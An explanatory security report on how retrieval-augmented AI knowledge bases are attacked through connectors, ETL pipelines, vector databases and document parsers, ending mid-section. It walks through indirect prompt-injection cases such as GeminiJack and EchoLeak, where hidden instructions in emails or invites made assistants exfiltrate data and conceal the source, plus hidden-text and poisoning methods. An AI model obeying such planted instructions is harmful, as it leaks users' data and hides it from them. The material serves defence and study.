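# Vector databases and data-loading pipelines as an attack surface for AI knowledge bases

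## How documents reach an AI knowledge base and where attackers can act

A knowledge base is a store of documents that an AI system searches before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model answers each question using passages fetched from such a store. A research team at Facebook introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It spread because a model's training data go out of date and contain little about any one company.

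The documents are usually stored in other systems, such as wikis, mailboxes, shared drives and websites. An ETL ("extract, transform, load") pipeline copies them, converts them and writes them into the store, then repeats the process to keep the copies current. An attacker can act at every step, and together these steps form the knowledge base's attack surface. A fault at any step can give the model false or outdated text, even when the model itself is working as designed.

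A company's support assistant might answer customers using the internal wiki, a shared drive, and the ticket system where customers and staff write to each other. The refund policy on the wiki gives customers 90 days to request a refund, until an editor corrects that to 30 at 9:20 on a Monday morning. The assistant should answer "30 days" from then on, but there are nine steps between the correction and that answer.

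### From the wiki page to the answer

**Extraction.** A connector logs in to one source and copies its content into the pipeline. This company has three connectors. Rereading the whole wiki every hour would be slow, so the wiki connector saves a watermark, the time up to which it should have read the wiki, and requests only pages changed since then. If the watermark is 9:00, the 10:00 run picks up the corrected refund page and moves the watermark forward. If the watermark is wrongly set to 9:30, the run skips the page because it was changed before then, and finishes without an error.

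**Parsing.** The connector delivers a file, such as an HTML page, PDF, slide deck or scan. A parser reduces it to plain text and discards the layout, menus and styling. All later stages work from that text, and nobody compares it with how the document looks on screen.

**Chunking.** The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, short passages that are stored and retrieved individually. Mu and colleagues write that the main point gets lost in a large chunk, while a small one may split a thought. Many pipelines overlap neighbouring chunks slightly so that a sentence on the boundary stays whole in at least one of them. The refund page might yield four chunks, only one of which contains the figure 30.

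**Embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A separate, smaller model computes it. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a person could read off. The commonest measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *q* for the question and *d* for the chunk:

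cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where each length is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

In an invented example where embeddings have only three numbers, the question "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" is (2, 1, 0), the old 90-day chunk is (3, 2, 1), the new 30-day chunk is (3, 1, 1) and a chunk about office parking is (0, 1, 3). For the 90-day chunk, the numerator is 2×3 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 8 and the denominator is √5 × √14, about 8.37, which gives a score of 0.96. The 30-day chunk scores 7 / (√5 × √11), or 0.94. The parking chunk scores only 0.14, so it correctly drops out. The two refund chunks score almost alike, since they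 differ by a single digit. The calculation doesn't take into account which text is newer or true, and in this case the outdated chunk scores higher.

**Deduplication** finds records that count as the same and keeps only one. Duplicates arise because pages get copied, emails get forwarded, and pipelines sometimes process the same material twice. The comparison may use an exact fingerprint of the text, its wording, or its embedding, so this step can come before or after embedding. An exact comparison treats the 90-day and 30-day chunks as different, but a looser one may well treat them as duplicates, and the pipeline then needs some way to choose which one to keep.

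**Loading.** The pipeline writes what remains to a vector database, which stores embeddings and returns those nearest to a query's embedding. Each record contains a chunk, its embedding and metadata such as source, version and permissions. Loading a correction takes two operations, adding the new records and removing the old ones. If the removal fails, both versions stay in the database. If several jobs write at once, there may also be a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which the operations finish.

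**Indexing.** Comparing a question with every record works for a few thousand records but is too slow for many millions. Most vector databases therefore search approximately, often with a graph called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). Each record is a point in the graph, linked to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every record, and each layer above it contains a much smaller sample, so links there span longer distances. A search starts at the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked point nearest the question until no link leads closer. It then drops down a layer and continues from the same point. On the bottom layer, it collects a short list of the best candidates. The search examines only a small fraction of the records, and it misses the nearest one if no chain of links leads there. Whether a search finds a record therefore depends on the links as well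 as the record's embedding.

**Search.** The system embeds the customer's question with the same model and retrieves the k nearest records, called the top-k. Mu and colleagues note that many systems first retrieve a longer list, then use a second model to re-rank it before selecting the final k. The search returns k records even if every record in the store is a poor match.

A small test with refund policies confirms that similarity search measures only how closely a text matches a question, not whether the text is true or the user may see it. The Taiwanese security writer Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, set up a store shared by two tenants, meaning two customers whose data must stay apart. One tenant had an approved policy of 30 days and an unapproved text giving 180 days, worded to resemble the question. The other tenant's policy gave 365 days. With real embeddings of 768 numbers,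 the approved text scored 0.716, the unapproved one 0.783 and the other tenant's policy 0.805. Restricting the search to the right tenant's records removed the 365-day text but not the 180-day text, which had the correct tenant label. The test used only three documents, two of them written to score well, and no HNSW index, so it doesn't show how often such texts would outrank approved ones in a large store.

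**The prompt.** Finally, the software pastes the chosen chunks and the question into the prompt, the text the model reads, and the model writes its answer. A bad document has no influence before this point. *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026) describes a second test, which separates the search stage from the prompt stage. A minimal RAG system ran five times with a clean store, five times with a hostile document that the search did not select, and five times with the document selected. Even in the last five runs, where the hostile instructions reached the prompt, the model carried on with its normal task. Five runs are too few to say how well models resist. A false refund period is also harder to resist than a hostile instruction, because a model can ignore an order unrelated to the question, whereas a plausible "180 days" answers the question.

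Mu and colleagues express the same point as two conditions for a planted text. It must be close enough to the target question to enter the top-k, and once in the prompt, it must be misleading enough to override the answer the model would otherwise give.

### Four positions for an attacker

Research on RAG security has concentrated on the later steps of the pipeline. Data poisoning is the largest topic in the literature that Mu and colleagues surveyed, at 28.4 per cent. They describe chunking and embedding as the two key steps in building a vector database, and in their account the attacker simply injects text into the knowledge base. In practice, an attacker needs a way to get the text in, and what they can do depends a good deal on which part of the system they can reach.

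The least privileged attacker can only write content in a source, as any customer with a support ticket can in the example. A customer might open a ticket stating that refunds run for 180 days, and the ticket connector will copy it like any other. This is free and doesn't require bypassing any security controls. But the attacker can influence answers only through the ticket's wording, and the record's metadata will identify it as a customer's ticket, so a carefully designed system can rank it below the wiki or exclude it.

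Someone with a trusted source account, such as a dishonest employee or a thief with an editor's password, can change the refund page itself. The pipeline processes the change like any other correction. The record's provenance, the evidence of where it came from and what was done to it on the way, will correctly show the right wiki, the right page and an authorised editor. The attacker can also delete the true figure so that nothing in the store contradicts the false one. The evidence of the change is then in the page history, which someone would have to check.

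An attacker with access to the pipeline's settings or saved state can change what the assistant reads without writing any content. For example, moving the wiki watermark from 9:00 to 9:30 keeps the correction out. The attacker could also point a connector at a folder open to everyone or loosen the rule for what counts as a duplicate. Staff who check the wiki will still see the right policy.

Direct access to the database gives the most control over a single answer. An attacker with this access can insert a record with any source label and any permissions, delete the correct record, or change a chunk's embedding, but not its text, so that searches no longer find it. These changes bypass the checks in the earlier steps. Attackers may get in through a stolen key, a database left open to the internet, or a flaw in the database software.

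These positions also call for different checks. Comparing the store with its sources can expose a record that someone inserted directly or a correction that never reached the store. It can't detect a false sentence in the wiki, because the store then matches its source.

### Poisoned or stale, attack or accident

A poisoned record is one that an attacker has placed or altered to change what the AI system says or does. A stale record is one that searches can still retrieve after its source was changed, deleted or closed to the reader. The 180-day ticket is poisoned, while the 90-day chunk is stale if it is still in the store on Tuesday. A check for suspicious wording or a doubtful origin would miss the stale chunk, because it was true when the pipeline loaded it and nobody forged it. The customer can't tell the two apart, since both produce a confident wrong answer.

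Stale text in a knowledge base can result from an accident or an attack. The 90-day chunk may survive because a deletion failed overnight, or because someone moved the watermark on purpose. False text can also be accidental. An editor who types 300 instead of 30 has introduced an error, but not a poisoned record, because there was no attacker. The people repairing the system need to know the cause, because a failed deletion calls for a repair to the pipeline, while a deliberately moved watermark calls for an investigation into who moved it.

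Even a faultless pipeline leaves some records out of date between runs. With hourly runs, the 90-day chunk stays retrievable from 9:20 until the ten o'clock run has finished. Exposure time measures how long a record can be retrieved before it has been checked, or how long a bad record can be retrieved before it is hidden. An attacker who knows the schedule may be able to use a gap that the company regards as normal operation.

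### How good the evidence is

This report sorts the evidence for these weaknesses into four levels, from strongest to weakest. In a real attack, someone used the weakness against a system without its owner's consent, and a record of the event exists. Real-product evidence means a researcher or vendor has shown the weakness in software that people use. Laboratory evidence comes from a system built for the test, as with Eric's three refund policies. The weakest level is argument only, meaning that someone has reasoned from how the software works but nobody has tried it.

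Each evidence level applies to a particular claim. If a vendor confirms that outsiders could write to its database, that is real-product evidence of the flaw, but the claim that somebody would use it to plant refund policies is still supported only by argument. Similarly, if a live assistant accidentally keeps quoting a withdrawn policy, that shows the fault exists in a real product, but not that anyone has exploited it.

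The best-known risk list in the field mixes these levels. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes rankings of software risks that many security teams work from, and OWASP (2026) brought out a new edition for applications built on large language models at the start of August. Number nine of its ten entries, LLM09:2026, is "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". According to Eric's summary, the entry treats the vector layer as a trust boundary, a place where data cross from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one. It lists these attacks:

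- leakage between tenants
- embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding
- poisoning at the moment of retrieval
- retrieval jamming, or interference with what a search brings back
- membership inference, which works out whether a given document is in the store
- poisoning of deduplication and of semantic caches, stores of earlier answers that a system reuses for similar questions

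*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from the training company HackerDNA, adds the vector-based memory of AI agents to the scope. It also states that many of these attacks exploit the geometry of the embeddings and work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious, so text filters may miss them.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes the entry's scope as unchanged from the year before. That is fair for the general subject, which OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* defined as weaknesses in how systems generate, store or retrieve embeddings. However, the entry now also explicitly mentions caches and deduplication. The attacks on Eric's list all concern the vector layer. Content that a pipeline takes in without validation falls under entry five, on data and model poisoning, so a team worried about its connectors has to read both entries.

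The entry slipped from eighth place to ninth under a new method. According to Invicti, community votes supplied three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter, with the data drawn from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Because such databases mainly record product flaws, many of these "incidents" are probably evidence of flaws in real products, and the count doesn't measure how many knowledge bases attackers have poisoned. HackerDNA mentions two flaws that the entry cites, one in the vector database Milvus and one in the RAG platform RAGFlow, both with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

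*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the pipeline itself in much more detail than the OWASP summaries. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote it for the organisation Crew Scaler in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. The paper is about systems in which several AI agents work together, and it covers pipelines and databases because the agents share them. It has five entries on vector databases (RMP_15) and twelve on ETL pipelines (RMP_16), which deal with saved timestamps, chunk overlap, duplicate thresholds, HNSW settings and the copying of data between database servers.

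The method used to compile the list limits its value as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to reason like an attacker about each component and explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI initially reviewed them for plausibility and technical accuracy, revising or removing entries that were redundant, wrong or off topic. The published taxonomy has 193 main items. The literature search for each threat was still under way at publication, and no one ran an attack at any stage.

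Both groups of entries show signs of this process. Two of the twelve pipeline entries describe the same trick of setting a saved timestamp back from November to January 2024, and both use the same hour. Three more describe the same gradual loosening of quality standards, so the seventeen entries contain about fourteen ideas. The references provide less support than their number suggests. An entry on loosening standards and one on colliding text fingerprints cite the same five works, which look more like general background than support for either claim. Nguyen and colleagues planned to sort every threat by maturity, from theory to active use, but none of the seventeen entries has a maturity label.

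On its own, then, the list is only argument, though its entries may still be correct. A state file is an ordinary file, and given how such pipelines work, one that reads a false timestamp from it will skip documents or load them again. This kind of reasoning doesn't show how often an attacker could get at the file or whether routine monitoring would catch the change. About half of the seventeen entries apply only if the attacker can already write to the pipeline's settings, its saved state or the database's storage. The three entries on slackening standards involve no attacker. Operators lower a threshold to let in terse technical notes, then lower it again for old records with missing fields, and the store fills with fragments. Nguyen and colleagues class this as poisoning, although they describe it as an accident.

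## Connectors and whose content they let in

A connector uses an account in the source it copies from, so it can copy only what that account can read. Anyone who can write in the source can add text for the connector to copy. An attacker who can only post in the source relies on the connector to copy the text into the knowledge base, so the knowledge base's security depends on both who can write in the source and what the connector's account can read.

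### What a connector inherits

Connectors often use a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and can usually read far more than any one employee. Microsoft's synced connectors for its Copilot assistant copy items from outside systems into a central index. Each item has content, metadata such as a title and web address, and an access control list of who may read it. Microsoft says that to set up the ready-made connector for Google Drive or Confluence, a customer needs administrator access to that system and credentials such as API keys or service account tokens. The setup in Atlassian's *Connect Google Drive to Teamwork Graph* relies on domain-wide delegation, a Google setting that lets one application act on behalf of every user in an organisation. The access is this broad because a company-wide search tool has to copy whatever any employee may read, then use the access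 lists to narrow each person's results.

Google's connector for the ticket system Jira needs only read permission to copy projects, issues, comments, attachments and worklogs, according to Google Cloud's *Jira Data Center configuration*. Read-only access prevents the connector from changing Jira, but anyone who can comment on an issue that the connector reads can, in effect, write to the knowledge base.

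If *R* is the set of items that a company's connectors can read, and *W*(*i*) is the set of people who can write in item *i*, then the people who can put text into the knowledge base *K* are

writers(*K*) = ⋃ *W*(*i*), for all *i* in *R*

where ⋃ combines the sets into one. Suppose the company with the refund policy has 400 employees, all of whom can save files on the shared drive, and 12 of whom can edit the wiki. With only the wiki connected, 12 people can write in the knowledge base. Connecting the drive raises that to 400. Connecting the ticket system raises it to everyone with an email address, although nobody has received a new permission in any of the three systems.

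Microsoft also offers federated connectors, which query the source live on behalf of the signed-in user. Microsoft says they don't index the content or need administrator access to copy it. This removes the powerful service account and the stored copy, but the same people can still write to the source, so a live search of a mailbox can still return a stranger's email.

### From outside message to internal record

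A customer who wants the assistant to quote a refund period of 180 days has at least three ways to get that sentence into the company's systems without an account there:

| Route | Where the text ends up | Who may read it | Field that identifies the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | An employee's calendar | The employee | Organiser |
| Email | An employee's mailbox | The employee | Sender |
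| Support ticket | The ticket system | Support staff | Requester |

The outsider sends a calendar invitation to an employee in the finance team, with the false policy in the description. Once the event is on the employee's calendar, the connector finds it at the next run because the event is newer than the watermark. The connector copies the title and description and attaches an access list naming the employee, who owns the calendar. The pipeline then chunks, embeds and stores the text like any other. When the employee later asks about refunds, the permission filter correctly lets the record through, because people may read their own calendars.

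The access list records who may read a text, not who wrote it, so a stranger's message can pass every permission check. A private mailbox is one of the easiest sources in the company for outsiders to write to, although it looks like one of the most protected. The organiser's address on a calendar invitation would identify the stranger, but only if the connector copies it, the later steps keep it, and the software that ranks records or builds the prompt uses it.

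### The argument for trusting internal data

Companies seldom spell out why their assistant should believe what it retrieves. The reasoning would run roughly like this:

1. The knowledge base contains only documents from the company's own systems.
2. Only employees can write in those systems.
3. Employees don't write false or hostile text there.
4. The pipeline preserves each text and the identity of its author.
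5. The assistant can therefore rely on any text it retrieves.

Many company assistants use documents from the company's own systems, and this is easy to check. But a document's location doesn't establish who wrote it or whether it is true. Outsiders routinely add content to these systems, because mailboxes, calendars and ticket systems are meant to receive messages from outside. Outsiders can also attack an assistant they can't use themselves, as researchers showed on two widely used products in 2025.

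### GeminiJack

The security company Noma Security discovered GeminiJack in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. The flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building AI-powered search. It allowed indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read instead of typing them into the chat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* breaks the attack into four steps:

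1. The attacker creates a Google document, calendar event or email with hidden instructions. These tell Gemini to search for sensitive terms and put the results in the web address of an image on the attacker's server.
2. An employee runs a routine search, which retrieves the attacker's text.
3. Gemini treats the instructions as valid and searches the company data it has access to.
4. Gemini's answer includes the image address. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the stolen data to the attacker.

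The attacker could deliver the text by email, invitation or shared document, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The employee didn't have to open any of them. Noma's researchers traced the problem partly to how companies set up their sources. Administrators choose in advance which sources the system may search, and it then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", which for a mailbox includes messages that arrive after the choice is made.

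Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and resolved the flaw by November. Noma published its account on 8 December. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google changed how the two products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems and completely separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fix keeps strangers' text out of searches or only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it.

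Noma demonstrated the theft in a video, so this is evidence from a real product, but neither magazine reports a victim. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor that classifies news reports about AI, is inconsistent. Based on one article, it labels the flaw a hazard because no harm had occurred, but its explanation for another article describes attackers exploiting the flaw to cause direct harm. Anyone counting incidents from such databases could easily record GeminiJack as an actual attack.

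### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, had found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot some months earlier. Only employees can use Copilot, which answers their questions using their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins with one email from any address. The email has to get past four obstacles.

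The email first has to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for instructions aimed at the model. The researchers worded their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. A search then has to select the email. The researchers made it long, with sections on many everyday office subjects, so that one would match whatever the employee asked. Ravia didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked or whether it used a vector database, but the email still came up for questions on various topics.

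Once in the prompt, the instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loads images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams site, would fetch any web address on request, so it passed the data on. The email also asked its "recipient" not to mention it, and Copilot's answer then left out the reference that might have alerted the employee.

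Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In ordinary computer security, the equivalent is a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to act for it. Here, the email gave its sender no direct access to company data, but the model that processed it had access to a great deal.

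Microsoft received a report of the flaw in January 2025, made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software flaws. The record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer.

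EchoLeak was also less new than that description suggests. Commenting on Ravia's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the attack an extended version of ones already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the danger arises in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The security company Radware later showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research function leak data from a Gmail inbox, a flaw OpenAI patched in August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). After GeminiJack, Miggo Security used a meeting invitation to make Gemini copy private calendar data into a new event, according to Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites*.

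All these attacks steal data, whereas the customer with the 180-day claim wants the assistant to give a wrong answer. The text must still get into the source and a search must still select it, but the attacker needs no image, outgoing link or instruction for the model to obey. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, but a plain sentence about refunds contains neither. They also report options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, which would keep out the false sentence but also every useful email from a customer or supplier. GeminiJack and EchoLeak are evidence from real products that a stranger's text can reach the model as company data. That someone would use the same route to plant a false policy is still an inference, though only a small step from that evidence.

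### Ask Astro and the loss of authorship

A company that knows who wrote each text may still lose that information when it copies the texts. The security firm Trail of Bits found this in 2024 when it audited Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions for the software company Astronomer. Ask Astro's pipeline loaded official documentation and blog posts into the vector database Weaviate, along with material that outsiders could write: GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and user-submitted code from a registry. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* reports four flaws, two of them in how the pipeline took in documents.

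One of these was rated low severity but directly affects authorship. For each GitHub issue, the pipeline downloaded the title, date, author, status, text and comments as separate fields, then combined them into one long string using a template. The author's name became ordinary text in that string, so a commenter who copied the template's layout could write what looked like an entire new discussion with official-looking authors. When the chatbot put several documents into one prompt, nothing reliably marked where one ended and the next began.

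A second bug in the same code let a commenter hide what others had written. The pipeline removed boilerplate by deleting everything between an opening phrase and the last occurrence of a closing phrase. If a thread contained the boilerplate, a commenter could repeat the closing phrase further down, and the pipeline would delete the comments in between. The discussion would still look normal on GitHub, but the stored version would contain only the text the attacker had left in place. After the audit, Astronomer's developers fixed how the pipeline handled GitHub issues.

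Trail of Bits points out that the forgery defeats a common safeguard. A developer might find the most authoritative statement in a discussion by looking for the username of someone at the company that makes the software, but this fails if the attacker can write the username too. At the company with the refund policy, a customer could add a fake reply from the head of support to a ticket, and an assistant that ranks staff replies above customers' claims would favour it.

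The flaw that Trail of Bits rated most severe was that Ask Astro never checked whether a source document still existed. An attacker could use several fake accounts to post a discussion shortly before a scheduled run, then delete it afterward. Trail of Bits calls this front-running, a term from earlier research on poisoned training data. With hourly runs, a thread posted at 9:58 and deleted at 10:10 would be public for only twelve minutes, too short for most moderators to notice, but could stay in the knowledge base indefinitely. The pipeline also did almost nothing to filter for quality. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise gave forum comments the same weight as the official manual.

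Trail of Bits attributes the missing deletion check mainly to the project's purpose. Ask Astro was built as an example for other developers to learn from, and such projects seldom include the moderation tools a company would need. But developers also copy these examples, and Trail of Bits chose Ask Astro partly because it expected many RAG applications to follow its design. The audit is now two years old, and although it examined a real product, it reports no attack on Ask Astro's users.

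### When the fault is in the code

The cases so far are all content injection, in which the attacker supplies text and the harm comes from a model treating it as fact or following its instructions. In code-level injection, an older kind of attack, the attacker's input changes the command that a program sends to a database or server.

SQL injection is a classic attack on programs that carelessly build SQL database queries by pasting a user's words between two quotation marks. If those words contain a quotation mark, the database ends the quoted text there and reads the rest as part of the command. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, possibly one that only machines inside the company can reach.

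Trail of Bits found a flaw similar to SQL injection in the Python client for Weaviate, which uses the query language GraphQL. The client put a backslash before each quotation mark in a user's input so that the database would treat the mark as text, but it skipped any mark that already had a backslash in front of it. Two backslashes in a row stand for one literal backslash, so a quotation mark after them still ended the string, and whatever followed became part of the query. The flaw affected every release of version 3, and Weaviate's developers have since fixed it.

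Weaviate's GraphQL interface can only read, so an attacker could not have planted or altered a record this way, but one query could fetch documents from two collections. If a company kept its public and internal chatbots' documents in the same database, a visitor to the public chatbot could have read the internal documents. The flaw was in how the system handled queries, not in a connector. The same mistake in a connector would probably be more serious, because connectors write to the database, though this is an inference and not a finding of the audit.

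EchoLeak used a forged server request to get data out of a real product, by making Microsoft Teams fetch the attacker's address. The same trick could bring internal data into a knowledge base through a website connector. If the connector follows every link on a page, an attacker could publish a link to an address inside the company's network, and the connector would store whatever it found there for the assistant to quote. This is also an inference from how such connectors work, and this report has no documented case of it.

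Developers can permanently fix code-level flaws, for instance by sending the query and the user's words to the database separately or by restricting a connector to a list of approved addresses, but they have no such fix for content injection. Reddy and Gujral note that ordinary language has no fixed format for a program to enforce, and Trail of Bits argues that no algorithm can flawlessly tell whether a forum post is misleading. Ask Astro's forged threads share features of both kinds of flaw. As in SQL injection, the attacker's text imitated the marks that separate one item from the next, but the text went to a language model, which cannot reliably treat some text only as data.

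### Provenance as a defence

Even if software can't judge whether a text is true, it can record where the text came from. In the simplest form of provenance, a connector stores the sender of an email or the author of a comment in a metadata field, taking the name from the source system and never from the text itself. Ask Astro received the right names from GitHub but pasted them into the document instead of keeping them in a separate field. Reddy and Gujral suggest including the origin in the prompt by putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to treat it as authoritative. How well this works depends on how reliably the model follows the instruction.

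A system can also give each source a level of trust and rank the wiki above customers' tickets. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines provenance weighting with other defences, applied when a document enters the store, when a search retrieves it and when the model answers. Across 100 target questions and three trials, the attack success rate fell from 79 per cent to 1 per cent. But the attacker in this laboratory test didn't adapt to the defence. The method also recovers the right answer only if poisoned texts are a minority of the top-k results, and the provenance weighting assumes that the origin tags can be trusted. If an attacker can forge a tag, as Ask Astro's commenters could forge an author, the weighting may favour the wrong text.

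Signatures make a document's origin hard to forge. A document's author or publisher uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the document's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that document and that nobody has changed the document since it was signed. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits, rejects any document without a valid signature, which stops outsiders who have no key.

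It does nothing against an insider who has one, as Patil shows in a short proof. The insider takes a genuine document, changes a number and signs the result. The signature is valid, so the system accepts the document. If ASR is the attack success rate, then for such an insider

ASR(provenance check only) = ASR(no defence)

Checks based on embeddings don't help much either. Patil changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, and the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998. Over 174 such pairs, the average was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Patil also offers a proof that this must happen, on the grounds that an embedding averages over all the words in a passage and only one has changed. The proof assumes that changing the number doesn't change the model's representations of the other words. In transformer models such as the two Patil tested,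 each word's representation depends on the words around it, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

RAGShield therefore also compares the figures themselves. It extracts each amount or percentage and what it refers to, for example "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars", and looks up the figure in other sources for the same item. If three sources give 15,000 and a new document gives 15,500, the system blocks the new document. A separate check flags changes outside the usual season, such as a tax threshold that changes in March even though the tax authority announces new thresholds in October or November.

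Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax authority. Patil made 430 altered versions of 86 figures that appeared in at least two passages, changing some by as little as one dollar. An embedding-based check missed 81.6 per cent of the altered versions, and RAGShield missed none. Patil also writes in the abstract that embedding-based defences missed 79 to 90 per cent "of the same attacks", but that range comes from a smaller test with 100 other attacks, in which Patil rebuilt three rival defences from their published descriptions.

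The design of the test partly explains the perfect score. Every altered figure had a true counterpart elsewhere in the collection, and the list of correct values came from that collection. When Patil considered an attacker who knew the method and wrote figures in unusual ways, such as in words, three of seven tactics worked and overall detection fell to 69.1 per cent. RAGShield raised no false alarms on 100 general passages, but these contained no government figures for it to check.

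False alarms would matter a good deal in practice. Suppose the example company applied the same comparison to its refund policy, and the editor corrected the wiki to 30 days while an old PDF on the shared drive still gave 90. Under Patil's rules, one disagreeing source is enough to make a new figure suspicious, so the system would block the correct figure and keep the outdated one. Tax thresholds change on known dates, which helps separate real updates from forgeries, but a refund policy can change at any time. If the policy appears only on the wiki, no other source would contradict a dishonest editor who changed it to 180 days.

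A signature proves different things depending on who signs. If the connector signs each text as it copies it, the signature proves that the text came from a certain place at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose a record that someone inserted directly into the database without the connector's key, but not the customer's ticket about 180 days, which would receive a valid signature like every other ticket. If the author signs, the system can refuse texts from people outside the company and ignore names that a commenter has merely typed. It would still accept a text from a thief with an editor's key, or from an honest editor who typed 300 instead of 30.

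Provenance also covers only the records that exist. If someone moves the wiki watermark so that the connector skips the correction, there is no new record to inspect, and the old 90-day record still has a valid signature because it came from the wiki. A signature on a PDF covers the file as the author signed it, but not the text that a parser extracts for the knowledge base, which is what the model reads.

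## Gaps between the file a person reads and the text that is stored

The example company's refund policy might also exist as a PDF on the shared drive. An employee who opens it may see "30 days" while the parser extracts "180 days", even if the file is valid.

### Why a document has no single text

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. Each command gives a position and some character codes, and a font in the file supplies the shape to draw for each code. A parser needs letters instead of shapes, so it looks up each code in a separate table called ToUnicode. If the table is missing, the parser falls back on the font's list of character names, and failing that, it treats the code itself as the letter. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and the table to agree. A code can draw an R on the page and stand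 for an A in the table. The separate table is useful because search, copying and screen readers all depend on it.

A Word file (DOCX) is a ZIP archive of XML files, which are text files that label each piece of content with tags. The body is in one file, while headers, footers and footnotes are in others. Li (2026) explains in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that a parser must decide which parts to read, whether to apply the display rules, and in what order to put the pieces. The standard for Office files runs to more than 5,000 pages, and parsers make these decisions differently. In one of Li's spreadsheets, a cell contains 1,000,000 but is formatted to show figures in thousands. Excel displays $1,000, but many parsers return 1,000,000.

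Style rules in an HTML page can hide a passage or move it off the screen in a browser, but a parser that reads only the source keeps it. Web pages can also load their own fonts. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues used altered fonts to hide text from a page's visitors.

Liu and Ming define what it would mean for the two versions to match. Let *V*(*D*) be the set of claims a person can see in document *D*, and *X*(*D*) the set of claims in the parser's output. Counting only claims that could change an answer, the output is sound if it adds nothing and complete if it loses nothing:

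sound: *X*(*D*) ⊆ *V*(*D*)  complete: *V*(*D*) ⊆ *X*(*D*)

A parser's output is unsound if it includes text that people can't see in the file, and incomplete if it drops or garbles text that they can see.

### Text that only the parser reads

The most common way to hide text is to give it the same colour as the background. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists several others, including tiny type, an image placed on top, full transparency and a position outside the page. Office files can also contain unseen text in speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet rows. If a supplier's PDF contains the 180-day sentence in white text on a white background, the parser returns it as ordinary text, and the stored chunk usually has no record of its colour.

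People already hide text from human readers in this way. Murray collected 113 online documents with hidden instructions for AI systems, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints of academic papers. Almost all the CVs told the model to recommend the candidate or do something similar. These were real attempts at manipulation, but Murray didn't measure whether any of them worked, and they targeted recruiters and reviewers rather than a company's knowledge base. An earlier case is closer to the refund example. In March 2023, according to Murray, the researcher Mark Riedl put white text on a personal web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give false information about Riedl.

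### Text that only people can read

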